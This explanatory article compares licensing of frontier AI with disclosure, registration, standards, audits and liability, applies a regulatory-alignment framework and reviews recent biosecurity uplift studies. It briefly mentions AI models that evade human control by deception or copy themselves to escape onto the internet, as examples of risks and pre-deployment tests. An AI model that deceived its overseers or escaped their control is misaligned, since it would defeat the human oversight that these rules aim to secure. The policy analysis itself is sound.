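# Licensing frontier AI compared with disclosure, standards and liability, and how AI rules can defeat their own goals

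## What is a license, and what are the other ways to regulate frontier AI?

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, a company needs one to sell a vaccine or run a nuclear power plant, and a lawyer needs one to practice. Since 2023, senators, researchers and some AI executives have proposed licensing the most powerful AI models, so that a developer would need a government body's approval before training or releasing one.

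Licensing is the most restrictive way to regulate frontier AI short of an outright ban. A government can also make developers publish information about their models, file information with an agency, meet written standards, submit to audits, or pay for harm after it happens. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and argues that any of them can fail to achieve its goal (vertical misalignment) or serve one public goal at the expense of another (horizontal misalignment).

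### Frontier models and the case for special rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it on a very wide range of text, computer code and often images, and it can then translate, write software, answer questions about chemistry and do many other things that nobody planned individually. Researchers call general-purpose models like this foundation models because other people can adapt them to their own tasks and build products on them.

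*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) added danger to the definition of frontier AI. Its 24 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, reserved the term for highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, one that can hack well enough to cause a catastrophe, and one that evades human control by deception. They chose the word "could" because some of their proposed precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They left out narrow systems, such as a program that searches for toxic molecules. Such a program may be just as dangerous, but its harms are easier to foresee and a more targeted rule may suit it better. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise to use in a regulation.

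Their case for special rules rests on three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can emerge without the developer expecting or noticing them. Once the public has access to a model, the developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. Models can also spread, because a developer may publish the trained parameters or a thief may take them, and anyone with a copy can try to strip out the safeguards. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, which is a strong argument for acting before release when a developer plans to publish the model itself. The argument is weaker when the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still patch it or switch it off.

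To address these difficulties, Anderljung and colleagues first wanted a process for writing safety standards, then registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and then a way to make developers comply. Licensing was one option for compliance, and another was a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations. In their scheme, a license enforces the standards, and an agency without standards would have little to judge an application by.

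### Six instruments

Disclosure rules require companies to publish information. For example, a law might make gas stations post their prices so drivers can use them to decide whether to stop. AI developers might have to publish information about a model's training data, its design, its performance on tests or the products that other firms build on it.

Registration requires people or companies to give the government information, but not to wait for it to approve their plans. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, a person who agrees to act as an agent of a foreign government or other foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and may not start the covered work before registering. Deliberate violations can bring up to five years in prison. According to Guha and colleagues, most proposals for AI registration would create a government database of developers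 and models, record each model's size, structure and training, and ban the operation of unregistered models.

Under a licensing system, the government decides whether a company may go ahead. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies, information about the manufacturer and a draft label. The agency reviews the file and, in some cases, inspects the manufacturer before making a decision. Officials have more discretion over some licenses than others. Occupational licenses often depend on fixed requirements for education and examinations, whereas agencies that license sensitive exports weigh applications case by case. Licenses also differ in what they cover. An AI license could apply to the training of a model, its release, or the company as a whole.

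A standard is a written specification of adequate practice. Senator Lindsey Graham noted at a Senate hearing in May 2023 that there are standards for making a ladder (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). A ladder standard might state how much weight a rung must bear. A standard binds nobody until a statute or contract requires it, or a court treats it as the measure of careful work. The initial standards that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for frontier developers were mostly about process. Developers would assess the risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, use the assessed risk to decide whether and how to release it, and repeat the assessment when new information turns up.

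In an audit, an examiner checks whether a developer or model meets a rule, a standard or the developer's own stated commitment. Accountants, for example, audit public companies' financial statements every year. One set of standards covers how the company reports its finances, such as when to count a sale as revenue, and another covers how the accountant verifies the report. The examiner's independence matters as much as the standards. In a first-party audit, the company's own staff do the examining. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, and in a third-party audit, the examiner is supposed to have no stake in the result. Guha and colleagues borrow a test of independence from accounting, which is that the auditor receives no money from the company except the audit fee. They note that a public inspector, who takes no fee at all, would pass a stricter test.

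Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused, and it usually takes a lawsuit to enforce. In Graham's ladder example, a buyer who falls when the ladder fails can sue its maker. The maker needed no permission to sell the ladder, so any protection the buyer had beforehand came from the maker's wish to avoid a lawsuit. Legislatures can weaken that incentive. Several senators at the 2023 hearing thought Congress had done so for social media with Section 230, a US law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Graham that his company was not claiming Section 230 protection for its models.

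### Three questions that separate them

Guha and colleagues sort their four instruments by asking whether the public gets information, whether a government body reviews or approves anything, and whether the duty applies before the product reaches the market. The first four rows below give their answers. The rows for standards and liability apply the same questions to two instruments they did not compare.

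| Instrument | Does the public get information? | Does a government body review or approve? | Does the duty fall before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | No | Limited | Yes |
| License | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Audit | No | Yes | No |
| Standard | Only if the standard calls for it | Not by itself | Depends on the practice it covers |
| Liability | Sometimes, through court records | No, though a court may judge afterwards | No |

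Only the license has a plain "yes" in both of the last two columns. The debate over licensing is about this combination of official judgment and early timing.

Some of the other answers are less certain, and Guha and colleagues call the classification approximate. The Justice Department makes foreign agents' informational materials available to anyone, so registration can inform the public as well as officials. The "yes" for government review of audits fits an inspection by a public agency better than it fits the yearly audit of a company's accounts, which a private firm carries out. The timing of audits is also open, since *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, an earlier policy brief by the same team (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), defines an audit as a check that can come before or after deployment. A legislature could also require a developer to publish its safety information before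 it releases a model.

### How the categories blur

Registration comes early but involves little judgment. If the registrar can refuse an application, registration becomes a license. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, "registers" pesticides, but it weighs the costs and benefits of each one and may decline to approve it. An audit involves judgment but need not come early. If the law requires an audit before release, and the developer can't release the model until the government accepts the result, the developer again needs official permission, whatever the requirement is called.

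Licensing and pure registration differ in what happens if the agency never answers. A developer that needs a license has to keep waiting, while one that only has to register can go ahead once it has submitted the form.

A single scheme can combine registration and licensing, as US regulation of medical devices does. Manufacturers must register with the FDA and list their devices before selling them. For the lowest-risk class, the controls apply once the device is on the market, but riskier devices can need advance approval and a manufacturing inspection. An AI law could work the same way, with a simple filing for most models and advance approval for a few. Such a law could accurately be called either a registration law or a licensing law.

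Disclosure can also turn into another form of regulation. Guha and colleagues point out that if the required information is extraordinarily expensive to produce, only a few companies can comply, and the rule works as a license or a ban for everyone else. A registration duty turns into disclosure when the agency publishes what it receives. Audit rules can introduce licensing by allowing only people with particular training or accreditation to perform audits.

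Courts can use standards to decide liability. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the 2023 hearing that her company wanted liability to depend on "reasonable care", which roughly means that a firm pays if it was careless. A court applying that test has to decide what a careful developer would have done, and a published standard is an obvious place to look. Ignoring a voluntary standard can therefore become expensive even if no agency enforces it.

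Readers can learn very little from the label a bill uses. They can learn more from who can refuse permission, on what grounds, and before which step. The step matters because a refusal before training prevents the model from being built, while a refusal before release leaves the developer with a finished model that it may still use internally and that someone may still steal.

### From the 2023 hearing to 2026

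Academics had proposed versions of the idea earlier, including an FDA for algorithms in a 2017 law review article. Licensing reached a much wider audience on May 16, 2023, when Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. According to Tech Policy Press' record of the hearing, Altman first proposed a licensing agency. Anyone building AI beyond a set level of capability would need the agency's permission, which it could later withdraw. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, with tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the open internet. Altman was therefore combining three of the six instruments, and the license would help enforce the standards and audits.

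The other witnesses disagreed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary. IBM wanted rules to apply to particular uses of AI, where the technology meets the public, and she said only "potentially" about requiring licenses for some tools. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not remember large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

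When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, Altman replied that he wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. Artificial general intelligence is a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Later retellings tend to leave out this condition on his proposal.

Two Senate proposals in 2023 included licensing, but neither became law. In July, Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to license dominant technology platforms, including those offering generative AI. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that combined registration, licenses, audits and public disclosure for advanced or high-risk models.

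By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position. Facing questions in the Senate again, this time about how the United States could win a global AI race, he said that requiring government approval of models in advance would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Fortune (2025) quoted him asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He held to that position in 2026, amid proposals for a mandatory federal sign-off before public launch and after President Donald Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to provide their models to the government. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that he urged lawmakers to reject the sign-off and instead fund more testing at the Department of Commerce, including more scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons. This would help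 the government find out what a model can do without giving it the power to stop the model's release.

His change of mind complicates the view that the AI industry consistently wants licensing. It also conflicts with his reasoning in 2023, when he tied the need for a license to more powerful models that did not yet exist. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), published that September, he spoke of "much, much, much more capable models" at OpenAI. He also said he had expected Congress to set a "basic framework" for advanced AI after his first testimony, which it still had not done more than three years later.

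## What does it mean for a rule to work against its own goals?

The senators and executives who debated licensing argued mostly about how strict the rules should be. Guha and colleagues first ask whether a rule would reduce the harm that prompted it even if every company obeyed. Their name for this question, the "regulatory alignment problem", comes from AI safety, where the alignment problem is the worry that an AI system will pursue something other than what people want. In a well-known parable, a chief executive whose company keeps running short of paper clips orders a powerful AI system to make as many as possible, and it kills everyone, including the executive, to get more material.

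The executive valued productivity, but the system's objective was to make paper clips, which was a poor substitute, and its behavior was far worse than anything the executive had in mind. Laws have the same three layers: something the public values, such as safety from pandemics; the objective lawmakers write into the statute; and what companies, officials and criminals do once the statute is in force. Guha and colleagues lay this out as a table with one column for each value. Vertical misalignment is a gap between the layers of a column, and horizontal misalignment is a conflict between columns.

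### Rules that miss their target

The vertical half of the idea is much older than AI policy. Guha and colleagues trace it to *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982) by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice. Breyer described regulatory mismatch, in which some regulation fails because of a "failure to correctly match the tool to the problem at hand".

The gap can be between a rule's objective and the value behind it. Lawmakers worried about carbon emissions from training AI models might tax heavy computing. But a ton of carbon dioxide from a steel mill does the same damage, so a general carbon tax would address their concern better. Even if every AI company paid the computing tax in full, most carbon emissions would continue.

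A gap can also open between the objective and the behavior that follows. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sees possible discrimination when an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants, the threshold for Black applicants is 40%. Many companies use this guideline to test whether an algorithm is biased, and they commonly pass by deleting the inputs that correlate most strongly with race or sex. If one of those inputs is the best predictor of job performance, the software passes the test but picks workers less accurately.

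Sometimes a rule changes almost nothing. Differential privacy protects people's records by adding statistical noise to the data, and numerical settings determine how strong the protection is. If a law requires differential privacy but doesn't limit the settings, a company can comply with settings so weak that the noise protects nobody.

### The bioweapons example

In 2023, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how a person might obtain them. The exercise got wide press coverage and added to calls for registering, licensing or restricting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One proposal was to restrict large open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download.

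The value here is safety from biological attack, and the objective is fewer large open-weight models in circulation. Restricting these models reduces the danger only if an attacker would learn something from one that is hard to learn elsewhere, could turn that knowledge into a working pathogen, and could not switch to another model. Guha and colleagues had doubts about each of these conditions.

Guha and colleagues thought that many models might do little more than repeat public material. In an appendix, they compared the chatbots' answers with passages from Wikipedia, which named the same four viruses. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because several of the Wikipedia passages only mention that experts worry about synthetic DNA, whereas a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong. They were more convincing when they pointed out that an attacker could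 switch to a smaller model or one that a company keeps on its own servers.

Guha and colleagues also asked whether a different control would do more. Making a biological weapon is already illegal, but according to the MIT exercise, some companies that make DNA to order do not belong to the industry group whose members screen their orders. Guha and colleagues suggested investigating those companies and auditing contractors that handle pathogens. They reasoned that capable laboratories and suppliers would be easier to control than AI models if the models were likely to multiply faster. They accepted that the risk might justify some restrictions on the most advanced future models.

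### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

Doubts about what models add date from 2023, and early experiments supported them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. An exercise by the research organization RAND likewise found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans.

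Later models did much better on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with access to several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four task sets with an expert comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Because the control group could read all of Wikipedia, this study is a much better test of the 2023 claim than the appendix was, and its results contradict that claim.

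Laboratory work is different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomized trial in which 153 novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks modeled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core steps (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

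So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants with models got further on most intermediate steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

One explanation for the poor results is that laboratory skill comes from practice and no chatbot can supply it. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that trials with newer models could find a larger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge”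 Barrier*, argue that inexperience offers little protection anyway, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The five people who finished without AI give that argument some support, although they had equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find.

The point about switching to other models has held up better. According to Chan and colleagues, a survey of specialized biological AI tools found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A rule aimed at large language models would not cover them. Some developers now measure what a new model adds to the models people can already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a pre-release version of Beam would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, would.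 The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection calls it statistically insignificant. Comparing a new model with an existing one also has a weakness that a larger trial would not fix. If each model helps only slightly more than the last, every release can pass while the help available keeps growing.

### Would controls on DNA suppliers do more?

Chan and colleagues regard DNA synthesis as a critical control point because it is where a sequence on a computer becomes a physical molecule. On November 5, 2026, the US government issued a national policy on screening DNA orders. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every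 order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and report suspicious ones. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to be using a federal grant. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported for a Chinese science newspaper that Kevin Esvelt, a co-author of the 2023 MIT exercise, welcomed the policy but worried that an attacker could split an order into short pieces from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy leaves out the many DNA-printing machines already in laboratories and applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about its reach abroad, since foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

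Better AI models could also weaken supplier controls, the approach that Guha and colleagues preferred. Conventional screening compares an order with known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI tools can redesign a harmful sequence so that it no longer resembles the original.

The example therefore holds only in part. The advice to look for a better control point is still sound, and universal DNA screening would probably do more than restricting open-weight models, because it applies whichever model an attacker uses. But we can no longer safely assume that models add little, and the best laboratory evidence comes from models that are more than a year old. There is now a reasonable case for both screening and restrictions. The case for restricting a particular open-weight model is weakest when people can already download something equally helpful.

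### When two goals conflict

Measuring bias can conflict with protecting privacy. To find out whether a benefits program turns away Black applicants more often than white ones, an agency has to know the applicants' race. But the Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to limit the personal information they keep. President Joe Biden ordered agencies to assess racial disparities in their programs, though President Trump has since revoked the order. Of 25 agencies, 21 reported data problems that hindered their assessments, according to a 2023 study that Guha and colleagues cite.

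Money and careful design can ease this conflict. An agency might run a voluntary survey, for example, or have a separate office hold the sensitive data. These measures take extra work and yield less complete information.

Restricting open-weight models involves a similar conflict, because outside researchers can test a model for bias or security flaws much more easily when they can download it. Guha and colleagues point to OSS-Fuzz, a project that continuously scans open-source software and has identified more than 30,000 issues. The analogy with software is limited, since nobody can recall a published model to fix it. Licensing also sets safety against competition if only the largest companies can afford to apply.

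### A conflict that no budget can remove

Some goals are incompatible as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a bank uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. These quantities describe how well it works for a group of applicants:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who would default.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
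- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the software fails to flag.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would repay but whom the software flags anyway.

They are tied together by a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. Out of N applicants, pN would default, and the software correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who would repay gives the false positive rate.

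Now take two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 (p = 0.5) | 200 (p = 0.2) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to get a wrongful flag as one in group B. The bank could lower group A's rate to 5% and keep the same precision (the share of flags that are right), but the software would then miss 80% of that group's defaulters instead of 20%. Or it could make both error rates equal across the groups, but a flag would then be right 94% of the time in group A and 80% in group B.

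As long as the base rates differ and the software makes some wrongful flags, equal precision and equal error rates cannot both hold, however good the engineering. Guha and colleagues cite a related proof from 2017 by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. No bank could comply with a law that required both kinds of equality, and a law that required only "fair" treatment would leave the choice between them to the bank or a regulator.

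Nobody has proved anything like this about the main conflicts in frontier AI, such as those between safety and openness or between safety and competition. How much pursuing one goal hinders the other depends on the facts and on how well lawmakers design the rule.

### What does the framework add?

One objection is that every law trades one goal against another. Drug approval, for example, delays useful medicines to keep out dangerous ones, and nobody calls that misalignment. Much of the framework is indeed familiar, and Breyer described mismatch four decades ago.

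The concept is mainly useful for distinguishing the complaint that a rule fails to achieve its goal from the complaint that it sacrifices too much to achieve it. People often discuss a restriction on open-weight models as a balance between safety and open research, which assumes that the restriction improves safety. If it improved safety a lot, the loss of research might be well worth accepting, but if it didn't improve safety at all, the public would lose the research for nothing. The fairness arithmetic is another reason to ask whether a conflict is impossible to resolve or only difficult.

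The framework can also make inaction look better than it is. Almost any rule misses part of its target, but a partial reduction in a catastrophic risk may still be valuable. Guha and colleagues also deliberately set politics aside, although a better rule elsewhere is an alternative only if someone enacts it. Two years after their article recommended a closer look at DNA suppliers, bills to extend screening to the whole US market were still pending in Congress.

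With those cautions, the framework comes down to questions that apply to a license, a disclosure rule or any of the other instruments:

1. What harm is the rule supposed to reduce, and would a rule that has nothing to do with AI reduce it more?
2. If every developer obeyed, how much would the harm fall?
3. Can developers do what the rule requires, and can the government tell whether they have?
4. How would people who want to avoid the rule respond?
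5. Which other goals would suffer, by how much, and could a better design reduce the cost?

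## How would a license for frontier AI work, step by step?

Whether licensing would reduce harm, and what it would cost, depends heavily on the details of the scheme. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company called Northfield plans to train a model called Heron in the United States, and Congress has created an agency to license frontier AI. Most of the procedure below comes from Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new types of aircraft. Other proposals change or omit some of the steps.

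### Does Heron need a license?

Salvador's scheme covers any model that its developer plans to train with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Northfield talks to the agency informally while its engineers are still designing the model, then reports how much computing it expects the training to take. If the figure were below the threshold, Northfield could go ahead without a license. Training Heron will take 3 × 10^26 operations, so Northfield has to apply.

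A compute threshold is convenient because the developer knows the figure before training starts and officials can check it. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and as training methods improve, a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. Salvador would therefore let the agency call in a model just under the threshold, or a smaller one with an unusual design. This would catch more dangerous models but make the law less predictable for developers.

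A capability threshold would track the danger more closely. But nobody can measure what Heron can do before it exists, so a capability threshold suits a license to release better than a license to train. Lawmakers could also license particular uses. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt suggested requiring approval for certain algorithms in certain applications, such as driving a car. An agency can test a driving program on a road, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to test one by one.

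### Permission to train

Northfield's application to train Heron has five parts:

1. a full description of the model, its training data and how Northfield plans to offer it
2. a training schedule, with the number of operations
3. forecasts of how well Heron will perform at set points during training, with margins of error
4. safety measures that will be ready when training starts and would still work if Heron turned out somewhat more capable than expected
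5. evidence that the data centers are secure against the thieves who are likely to want the model

The forecasts matter most because the agency uses them to decide how much protection Heron needs. Northfield pays for unnecessary security if its forecasts are too high, and the agency may interrupt the training if they are too low. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application and can inspect the sites before giving permission.

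Over the following months, Northfield saves and tests intermediate versions of Heron. If Heron does better than forecast, Northfield has to revise its predictions and may have to tighten security. If Heron already matches the best existing models a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly, the board can halt the run.

An agency that licensed only releases would have none of these powers. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why it might need them. A thief could take a model before its release, or an employee could leak it. Companies also use new models internally and hire people to test them, so a model can affect the outside world while it is officially still in development. Some models may never go on sale because the developer would rather use them to create intellectual property and sell that. Licensing training would also help officials keep up with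 the technology.

Drug regulation once had a similar gap. A 1938 US law required a government review before a company could sell a new drug, but doctors could give the drug to any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment. Tutt recounts that the American company behind thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, distributed tens of thousands of doses this way before it applied to sell the drug. A developer whose whole staff worked with an unlicensed model would be using the same loophole.

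Only a few industries need permission at the development stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and American laboratories must register before they handle certain dangerous pathogens. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points to nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to operate it.

Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other forms of regulation look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing the models of the day could impose a burden out of proportion to the risk. They wanted the risk to pass "a high threshold of severity" first, but they didn't say how high, so people who accept their whole argument can still disagree about whether to require licenses now. The biology studies of 2026 make it harder to say that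 models are far below any reasonable threshold, although the laboratory trial found no clear effect.

Salvador suggests that a government could start with licenses to release models and add licenses to train them later, once they become more attractive to thieves. This would be easier to set up, but officials would have to notice the growing risk of theft in time.

### Tests and a decision

While Heron trains, the agency lists what Northfield will have to prove before release, and Northfield plans tests to prove it. In aviation, such requirements can be extremely precise. The FAA requires a twin-engine plane to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the takeoff surface, and emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions because parts of its design were unusual.

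Officials know much less about how an AI model can fail. They could adopt a broad principle, for example that Heron must not substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, or a specific rule, such as a maximum score on a named test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, and adding more rules as regulators learn. One drawback is that the agency would have the most discretion in its early years, when it had the least experience.

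Once Heron is trained, Northfield runs the tests and writes an argument for how the results show that Heron meets each requirement. For biological weapons, Northfield might try to show that Heron refuses dangerous requests, that users can't easily get around the refusals, and that Heron would add little to what they could find elsewhere. The agency then checks the evidence.

It makes sense for the developer to do most of the testing, since it knows the model best and can bear the cost. But it also has a motive to cheat, as Volkswagen did when it put devices in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators found out when an employee defied instructions and told them. To make cheating harder, Salvador would have officials watch some of the experiments, repeat a secret selection of them and keep some of their own tests private. The officials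 would need full access to Heron and some way to confirm that the model they tested is the one Northfield later releases. Even if the developer tests honestly, the tests may fail to detect a danger.

The board can approve Heron, ask for more evidence or refuse. If it refuses, Northfield can modify the model, which means repeating many of the tests, or ask to release Heron more narrowly, perhaps only to customers it has vetted. A narrower release will often be quicker, so the agency might change how companies offer their models more often than it blocks a release altogether.

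The law also has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. This protects developers from slow officials, but it lets products through by default when the agency is overworked. If the law instead requires explicit approval, a delay hurts the developer and its customers.

### After release

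If the board approves Heron, Northfield receives a document listing the permitted forms of release, and any other release is illegal. Mark and Scher treat publishing a model's parameters and offering access through the developer's servers as separate steps that may each need approval. This distinction is sensible because nobody can take back a published file. Tutt similarly suggested that an agency could approve a driving program for highways only and penalize other uses.

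Developers often retrain a released model to fix a flaw, and new software built around a model can make it more capable even if the model itself hasn't changed. Under Salvador's scheme, Northfield would tell the agency when it retrained Heron and, if the changes were significant, repeat a sample of the tests while Heron stayed available. It would also report incidents and periodically retest Heron with the latest tools. Requiring the agency to approve every update in advance would delay urgent security fixes.

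Proposals also differ on whether licenses should expire. Salvador sees no need for routine renewal, because the frontier moves so quickly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI chips that would carry out very large training runs only with a valid cryptographic license. If the license lasted a limited time, the authority could end permission by declining to issue another, without the developer's cooperation. This is a big advantage over a paper license. But it would be dangerous if the chips needed a license for every task, because the authority could then remotely shut down whole data centers. One remedy in the proposal is a set of safe, basic tasks that the chips would always perform.

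If inspectors find that Northfield has broken its license conditions, they can fine the company or suspend or revoke the license. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that fines have little effect on rich technology companies, which budget for them, and that control over market entry gives companies a much stronger reason to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests selling the latest AI chips only to developers that accept oversight, which could provide another incentive.

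The agency still has to catch violations. Salvador thinks it would be fairly easy to detect an illegal training run of Heron's size, because few data centers could handle one. It would be much harder to discover that Northfield was secretly using an unapproved model internally, or had swapped in a different model after the tests. Revoking the license for an open-weight model after its release would be too late, so the decision before release is effectively the agency's last chance to stop it.

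### Licensing the company instead

The agency could also license Northfield as a company, as governments license banks. It would examine Northfield's security, staff and risk management, without having to start again with every new model. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. Revoking a company's license would also shut down its harmless products, so officials might hesitate to do it.

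| License | What needs permission | What it could prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | Starting a large training run | Theft or internal misuse of a model that the developer can't protect | Dangers that appear only after training |
| To release | Selling access to a model or publishing it | Public access to a model that fails its tests | Theft, leaks and internal use before release |
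| For the company | Developing frontier models at all | Development by a company with poor security or management | A dangerous model from a well-run company |

The American proposals of 2023 combined these forms in different ways. The framework from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covered developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent body. To get a license, they would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. Although the type of model determines who needs a license, the conditions mostly concern how a company operates. The framework doesn't specify whether a developer would need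 the license before training, or what test result would justify a refusal.

*Governing AI*, a blueprint Microsoft published in May 2023, proposed licenses for the most powerful models and for the data centers that run them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared a powerful model to an airplane or a bus, which has to pass a safety review, and said it "probably should get a licence", according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*. Data centers are practical to license because they are large, expensive and hard to hide, and good security at a data center protects every model inside. But a data center license would not show whether a particular model was safe, so it can only supplement a review of the model.

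Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a bill that would have required licenses for dominant technology platforms instead. Their size makes these platforms a natural target for rules on competition or privacy, but using it as the trigger for rules on catastrophic risk is a clear case of vertical misalignment. If Northfield were a start-up, it could release Heron without a license, and a dominant platform would need one even if its AI were harmless.

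### Why a veto produces evidence

Scholars call licensing "approval regulation" when it depends on experiments with the product. Much of the theory comes from studies of the FDA, especially those by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard. The regulator's veto keeps some dangerous products off the market, and it also changes what companies learn about their products.

In 1937, an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, to make a sweet-tasting medicine for children. It checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether the mixture was poisonous. More than 100 people died. The company could have prevented the deaths with existing toxicity tests, but it was free to sell the medicine without them. Congress passed the 1938 drug law in response, and Tutt quotes Carpenter's view that the "essential lesson" of the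 disaster was the need for official clearance before sale.

A simple calculation shows how a veto changes the incentive. Suppose releasing Heron is worth V to Northfield, a thorough safety test costs c, and there is a probability q that the test will reveal a serious danger. If Northfield released a dangerous model, it would lose L in lawsuits and customers. Without a license, the test is useful only if a bad result would persuade Northfield to hold Heron back, which would save L but sacrifice V. The expected gain from testing is:

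q × (L − V) − c, if L is greater than V

−c, if it is not

With a license, Northfield earns nothing until it produces the evidence, so its expected gain from testing is:

(1 − q) × V − c

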